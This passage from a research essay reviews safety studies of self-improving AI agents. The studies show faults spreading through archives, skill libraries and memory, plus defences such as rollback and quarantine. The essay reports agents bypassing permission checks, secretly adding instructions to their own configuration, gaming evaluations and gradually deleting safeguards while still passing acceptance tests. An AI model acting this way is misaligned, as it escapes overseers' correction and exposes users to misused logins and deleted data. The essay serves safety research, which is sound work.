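People also have to notice a problem before they can stop it. In another reported case, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Stopping the agent then would not have undone its earlier actions. Even in a simulation, a stopped run leaves behind its stored solutions and any faults they inherited.

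### Safety before deployment

Sheth and colleagues argue that safety work on open-ended agents must come before deployment. They adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness and conclude from its novelty condition that people won't be able to anticipate harmful results, so a single safety check at the start can't be enough.

The conclusion about repeated checks is sensible, but the argument doesn't establish that harm is unpredictable. An observer may not be able to predict the next robot's gait but still be quite sure that a simulated robot can't hurt anyone. Learnability, the definition's other condition, is also a reason to keep monitoring.

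They also express the problem mathematically. The estimated risk of a future output *A*, judged by an observer at time *t*, is

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

Here *h* is the harm the output does, *E* is the expected value and *M_t* is what the observer has learned by time *t*. An output is acceptably safe if its risk is at most a threshold ε. In the formula, safety certification fails if the observer's risk estimate at time *t* is below ε for one output but above it for a later one.

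Suppose that ε is 0.1 and that, after ten outputs, the observer puts the risk at 0.02 for output 11 and 0.3 for output 50. The formula counts this as a failure, but the observer has already foreseen the danger and can refuse to approve the run past output 11. It is more worrying if the observer at first puts the risk of output 50 at 0.02 too, and raises it to 0.3 only after seeing 40 outputs. To capture this second case, the formula should compare estimates made at different times.

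Sheth and colleagues also claim that open-ended systems are hard to align because they don't optimise a fixed objective. That is true of novelty search, but POET and the Darwin Gödel Machine, both of which they cite as open-ended, use fixed scores. A designer can inspect such a score, though the surprising cases show that inspection often misses loopholes.

It is also unclear how much they want to hold back. In one place, they call for people to address the risks before further development, but in reply to critics who fear that caution will slow useful work, they say they don't want to constrain development broadly. The milder demand, for safety work before deployment, fits their evidence better because their most concrete cases come from agents already in use.

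Hughes and colleagues see safety and open-endedness as less opposed, and want researchers to pursue both together because many safety problems also make a system useless. For example, a search over all of mathematics might drift into obscure theorems unless someone can direct it. The system should also alert its users to unexpected and important results. Hughes and colleagues say that directing such a system towards an objective while keeping it open-ended is an open problem.

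They also point out that if people can no longer understand what a system produces, it is by definition no longer open-ended for them, because they no longer learn from it. This gives designers who want open-endedness a reason to keep the system understandable. But the system would keep running even if it no longer counted as open-ended for people, and other observers might still find it open-ended. The definition therefore does not protect people if designers care more about results than about understanding them.

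### Whether steering costs discovery

Sheth and colleagues describe speed, novelty and safety as an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two must make the third worse. Their example is again OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days while its public registry of add-on skills grew to more than 5,400. A security audit of the registry found 512 vulnerabilities. OpenClaw plausibly grew too fast to stay safe, but without a comparison with a similar system that grew more slowly or took more care, the example doesn't show that safety must suffer. The claim could hold only for systems that already make the best use of their resources, since a badly designed system could improve on all three at once.

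In some experiments, steering a search towards higher scores made the results worse. The Darwin Gödel Machine did worse when it always chose its best agent as the parent, and so did Dominated Novelty Search when it strongly favoured the fittest parents.

Other kinds of steering helped, such as the human choices in the maze and the minimal criterion in Dharna and colleagues' game-playing system. Whether steering helps seems to depend on whether it contains accurate information about the route. Someone who can see the whole maze may recognise useful stepping stones, and a criterion that removes impossible levels prevents wasted effort.

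None of these experiments measures what a search loses by avoiding harm. One proposal in *Position* is to let a search explore only within a small distance of behaviours already known to be safe. Suppose behaviours are points on a line, point 3 is safe and the permitted distance is 1. The search can try point 4 and, if that proves safe, move on to 5. But if everything from 6 to 8 is dangerous, it can never reach a useful and safe solution at 10. The rule would then prevent a discovery because the only stepping stones to it were unsafe. How often this happens has to be tested, and would also depend on whether the distance measure places behaviours with similar risks close together.

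Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark that could measure such an effect. In a MAP-Elites search whose niches are different kinds of image, a designer would label some niches desirable and others forbidden. The algorithm would have to find high-scoring images for the desirable niches without ever finding one for a forbidden niche. In a simpler version, novelty search would have to find as many different robot behaviours as possible without testing any that make the robot crash into a wall.

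It is hard to avoid testing forbidden solutions because ordinary MAP-Elites learns where a solution belongs only by evaluating it. Deleting the forbidden niches would keep bad solutions out of the archive but would not prevent the trials that reveal them. This may not matter in a simulation, but a real robot would already have crashed. A safe algorithm would need to predict the result of a trial well enough to skip it, and each mistaken prediction would either allow a crash or discard a harmless solution that might have been a stepping stone.

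Neither Ecoffet and colleagues nor Sheth and colleagues report such a test. A useful test would run the same search with and without the restriction, on the same budget and over many random seeds, and count the good solutions lost and the harmful ones avoided. It would still cover only harms that someone had thought to list.

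## Faults that pass down a lineage

Some faults enter an archive unnoticed, as part of a solution that scores well. If the search later uses that solution as a parent, its offspring start with the same fault.

### How a fault spreads

In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) explain the mechanism with two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. The first uses it once and keeps no record. The second saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for the task and reuses the skill in later work, so only the second agent can pass the mistake on.

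Selection removes a fault only if the fault lowers the score. A coding benchmark counts solved tasks, so it doesn't penalise an agent for bypassing permissions unless one of its tests checks for that. The faulty agent may score slightly higher, because skipping a check saves time.

Suppose an archive holds 20 agents and one of them has such a fault. The algorithm picks parents at random, children always inherit the fault from a faulty parent, and the archive keeps every child. The next child has a 1 in 20 chance of being faulty, so the expected number of faulty agents is 1.05 out of 21, which is still 5%. The same calculation holds at every later step, so the expected share stays at 5% however large the archive grows.

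The number of faulty agents still grows, to an expected 5 in an archive of 100 and 50 in an archive of 1,000. Runs vary widely. When the archive reaches 100 agents, the original faulty agent will have no children in about 19% of runs. About one run in seven will eventually settle at a faulty share above 10%.

If the fault raises an agent's score from 50% to 52%, the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents makes that agent about 10% more likely to be picked than a sound agent with the same number of offspring. If that advantage stays constant, the expected share of faulty agents rises to about 6% at 100 agents and 7% at 1,000.

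This growth is slow because the archive never deletes its sound agents. But people are unlikely to use a random agent from the archive. If they choose the highest scorer, they will get a faulty one every time, even though more than nine in ten of the stored agents are sound. A search that keeps only a single line has no reserve of sound agents, so once a faulty version replaces the current one, every later version inherits the fault until an edit happens to remove it.

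### Losing safeguards one at a time

The fault may also be a missing safeguard, which can cause no symptoms while other safeguards still work. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied agents that rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version only if it passes an acceptance test. They note that the Darwin Gödel Machine gamed part of its evaluation. In most of Liu and Long's runs, each accepted version replaced its parent, leaving a single line of descent.

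In their main environment, AppWorld, an agent does chores for a user in simulated apps, and its notes sometimes contain another user's login details. The starting instructions had four safeguards:

- a label on each note naming its owner;
- a rule to check any login in the notes against the user's own;
- a check of the account after logging in;
- a general rule against using anybody else's login.

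So and colleagues measured how often the agent misused a login under all 16 combinations of these safeguards. With their main model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, either of the first two was enough to keep misuse at or below 5%, while the other two reduced it but not to that level.

Deleting the labels therefore changes almost nothing, because the second safeguard still works. This is what So and colleagues call a masked deletion. But it reduces the agent's margin, the number of further deletions needed to push misuse above 5%, from 2 to 1. Losing the second safeguard as well would leave the agent unprotected.

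In most runs, the researchers proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard in each of eight generations. The simplest acceptance test kept a new version if it solved more tasks in a batch of 40. It accepted 48% of the deletions, and five of six runs ended with an unprotected agent. When the test required a statistically significant improvement, it accepted 4% of them, and no run ended with an unprotected agent.

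The stricter test worked in AppWorld because the safeguards there had little effect on the agent's performance. In a second environment, where agents clear out old data, the safeguards used up steps. With a limit of three steps, the DeepSeek agent completed 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none, so deleting them was a real improvement by the test's measure. The only safeguard that was sufficient by itself was the rule that the agent must ask an owner before deleting data, and 15 of 20 proposals to delete that rule passed the significance test.

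When one safeguard lowered task success by about 15 points, all six agents kept it in runs with 20 tasks per test batch, but none did in runs with 40. Larger batches make smaller gains detectable, including the gain from dropping a safeguard.

Checking for harm directly only partly helped. One test examined each new version in 120 risky trials, and none of its six runs ended unprotected, but five finished with a margin of 1. Next, So and colleagues moved the finished instructions to a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, and compared only agents that still looked protected under DeepSeek. Agents that had passed the significance test misused logins in 0.4% of trials, compared with 30% for those from the looser tests.

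With two stronger models, the difference was only about 2.5 points. Qwen3-30B also completed only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few people would choose it for this work. The result shows that a lost safeguard can matter after a change of model, but it doesn't show how often that would happen.

The most direct remedy was to retest each new version with each remaining safeguard removed in turn. This kept all six AppWorld runs protected without lowering task success. It also protected every run in the second environment, but the agents' task completion rate there was 35 percentage points lower.

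### Old scores in an archive

A stored solution can also become faulty when conditions change after it enters the archive. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, using programs that decide whether an agent has permission to act. Language models edited the programs to make them more efficient. One edited program stored an earlier permission and rechecked it only when a local record changed, yet it passed every test.

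The researchers then changed the service so that someone could withdraw a permission elsewhere without changing the local record. The original program still worked because it checked permission on every request. The more efficient version kept acting on permissions that had been withdrawn.

Forty-eight of the runs used a true archive, which combined OpenEvolve's database with the Darwin Gödel Machine's code for choosing parents and updating its archive. In 22 of these runs, the system was still selecting the same unsafe program after 100 iterations. Each of those archives also contained a correct program, but the unsafe one scored higher on the old tests.

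When the researchers ranked the same stored programs by current tests, the system selected a correct program in all 48 runs. On separate tests that combined events in new ways, 6 of those 48 selections were unsafe, compared with 24 under the old scores. All 22 original failures came from runs where GPT-5.6 Sol did the editing, and none from runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rate of 22 in 48 is weak evidence of how common the problem would be elsewhere.

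It also mattered which programs the system rechecked. In a related set of 72 runs, requiring only the parents to pass the new tests still left 22 runs with an unsafe program in use at the end. When only the program in use had to pass, no run ended with an unsafe program in use, as measured by the same tests, even though some of the parents were unsafe.

Other experiments kept a single line of programs. In each generation, a model wrote two new versions, and the system compared them with the current program. If all three failed the safety test, a common rule kept the current one, so detecting a fault did not stop the faulty program from running. In 14 cases where all three failed, this rule left an unsafe program in use every time. Going back to the original program was safe every time, as expected, since the original was correct.

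### Skills and memories

Many agents now store and reuse pieces of what they have learned, without keeping complete earlier versions of themselves. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a growing library of written skills. After each of five rounds, a model that could see the existing library wrote new skills based on the agent's recent work. The share of tasks solved rose from 48% to 62% by the third round, when the library held 105 skills, then fell to 50% by the fifth, when it held 179.

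The researchers found eight harmful skills and deleted them, which recovered 1.7 of the 12.3 points lost. When they also deleted the skills derived from those eight, they recovered 6.7 points. In one case, a poor skill for resolving conflicts between versions of code had given rise to two others, which kept causing failures after it was deleted.

These differences are small for a test of 50 tasks, in which one task is worth two points and the confidence intervals are about 30 points wide. Shang and colleagues conclude that no later repair can restore the lost performance. Deleting skills from the final library cannot restore it, but someone who had saved a copy of the third-round library could load it again, though they would lose any useful skills added later.

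Skills can also carry unsafe behaviour. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-learning methods, all using the same language model. Each combination worked through 25 sequences of tasks that alternated malicious and ordinary requests. The researchers then cleared everything except the skill library and gave the agent three ordinary tasks.

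Agents saved unsafe skills in all 21 combinations, retrieved them in the new session in 19, and caused harm there in 15. In the two combinations examined more closely, the rate of harm in the new session rose from 16% to 35% after three malicious tasks. Without saved skills, agents did almost no harm on the same tasks.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found a related problem in agents with no malicious requests in their past. The agents stored experience from harmless tasks and retrieved the three most relevant entries at each step. The rate at which they carried out harmful requests rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks. On one web-browsing test, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In agents that kept adding experience as they worked, the rate rose early and did not return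 to its starting level in any of them.

Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, and the rates stayed close to their starting levels, which ruled out longer prompts as the cause. Their explanation is that the memories record how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them. If so, no single entry is faulty, and searching for a bad one to delete won't help. Adding experience of refusing harmful tasks reduced the harm, but the agents then refused some harmless requests too.

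*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a 2026 survey, calls the inheritance of agent memory Lamarckian, after the idea that parents pass on traits they acquire during life. A new agent that receives its predecessor's whole memory also receives any false information in it, along with private details about people the new agent has never served.

The studies differ in what they store, which affects how a fault passes on and what people can do about it.

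| Study | What the system stores | Form |
|---|---|---|
| So and colleagues | The latest accepted instructions | Single line in most runs |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 48 runs | Many complete programs with their scores | True archive |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues, main experiments | The current program, plus earlier ones where rollback needs them | Single line |
| Shang and colleagues | Written skills for one agent | Growing library of parts |
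| Mao and colleagues | Written skills for one agent | Library of parts, revised as it grows |
| Zhao and colleagues | Experience from past tasks | Memory of one agent |

Only one row describes an archive in the sense of MAP-Elites or the Darwin Gödel Machine, so most of this evidence concerns inheritance in general. A skill library most resembles CodeEvolve's use of stored programs as inspirations, since a new entry can draw on several old ones.

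### What an archive offers in return

An archive that spreads faults can also help people find them if it keeps old solutions and a record of how they are related. Zhang and colleagues discuss traceable self-modifications as one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's safety measures. Each agent has one parent, so anyone who finds a fault can trace it back to the change that introduced it and forward to every agent that might have inherited it.

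Faults are harder to trace when a new solution draws on several old ones. Shang and colleagues point out that existing skill libraries don't record which skills were in view when a model wrote another. They count a new skill as a descendant of every skill that was in view. The agent had the whole library in view, so a bad skill from the third round is an ancestor of every skill in the fourth and fifth. Deleting all its descendants would remove two rounds of work, most of it probably unaffected.

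Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a form of rollback that returns to an earlier program only if it passes the current tests, and stops the agent if no earlier program passes. Over 12 generations, runs using this rule ended with correct programs and still cut running costs by more than 43% on average, not counting the cost of the tests. Rechecking is necessary because some programs that had passed the old tests failed after the service changed. In one experiment, a change made every stored program invalid, so the only safe choice was to stop until the editor wrote a new one.

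An earlier version can also be a better place to start a repair. Researchers had three models edit 42 failed programs for six generations. At the end, 14 of the 42 were still unsafe when the models kept editing the failed program, but only one was when they went back to the original program each time. The gap was large for one model and absent for another.

Quarantine sets a suspect solution or branch aside without deleting it. Mao and colleagues tried it as part of SafeEvolve, a system that records each skill's origin and revisions, removes unsafe steps and retires skills that keep causing harm. On the OpenClaw agent, SafeEvolve cut harm in the new session from 21% to 4%, but completion of ordinary tasks also fell, from 53% to 41%. A second version, which quarantined the original skill whenever a repair removed too much of its usefulness, completed 52% of the tasks, with harm at 5%. The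 second version also changed other rules, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quarantine.

Comparing relatives can show where a fault came from. If two agents share a parent and only one has the fault, the edit that produced that agent probably caused it. Gong and colleagues warn that when several descendants share a fault, they may have inherited it, or the same language model may have made the same mistake in each. Testing the parent and checking unrelated branches for the fault helps to tell which happened. Zhang, Wang and colleagues made this kind of comparison by keeping an unedited copy of each original program. After the service changed, every copy still worked, but 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised became unsafe, which suggests that the edits were the cause.

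Researchers have rarely tested these benefits. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that only 27 of 435 works had any way to roll back, and that none reported how well recovery worked or what resources it required. The experiments by Shang and colleagues and by Zhang, Wang and colleagues begin to fill that gap. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), another survey, lists recovery from contaminated memory as an open problem.

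Rollback also can't undo everything. The 2026 survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* argues that a claim of recovery should state which descendants people found, repaired and tested, and which they couldn't reach. It counts summaries, cached plans and outputs that have left the system as descendants. Going back to an earlier agent won't unsend an email or change a copy that somebody else has downloaded.

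### Harmful traditions

Human groups also pass on practices that hurt them. Among the Fore people of Papua New Guinea, mourners used to eat parts of their dead relatives at funerals, which spread a fatal brain disease called kuru. The disease could take decades to appear, so it was hard to connect with a particular funeral. The practice had largely ended by about 1960, but people infected earlier kept falling ill for decades. Like rollback, ending the practice prevented further spread but did not undo the harm already done.

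Faulty practices last partly because people often copy a whole procedure without checking each part. In a 2005 experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten, young children watched someone open a puzzle box using some pointless steps. The children copied those steps even when the box was transparent and they could see that the steps did nothing. Chimpanzees mostly skipped the pointless steps when they could see inside.

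An archive copies just as unselectively, but its records let researchers list every descendant of a faulty agent. The Fore had no list of which funerals had spread kuru.

Checking each part separately has its own risks. Bitter cassava contains cyanide, and Henrich describes how some Amazonian peoples grate, wash, boil and rest it over several days. Boiling alone removes most of the bitterness and the immediate stomach trouble, but it can leave enough poison to cause illness after years of eating it. A cook who dropped the other steps one at a time, keeping each change that saved work and made nobody sick that week, would be using much the same test that allowed So and colleagues' agents to lose their safeguards.
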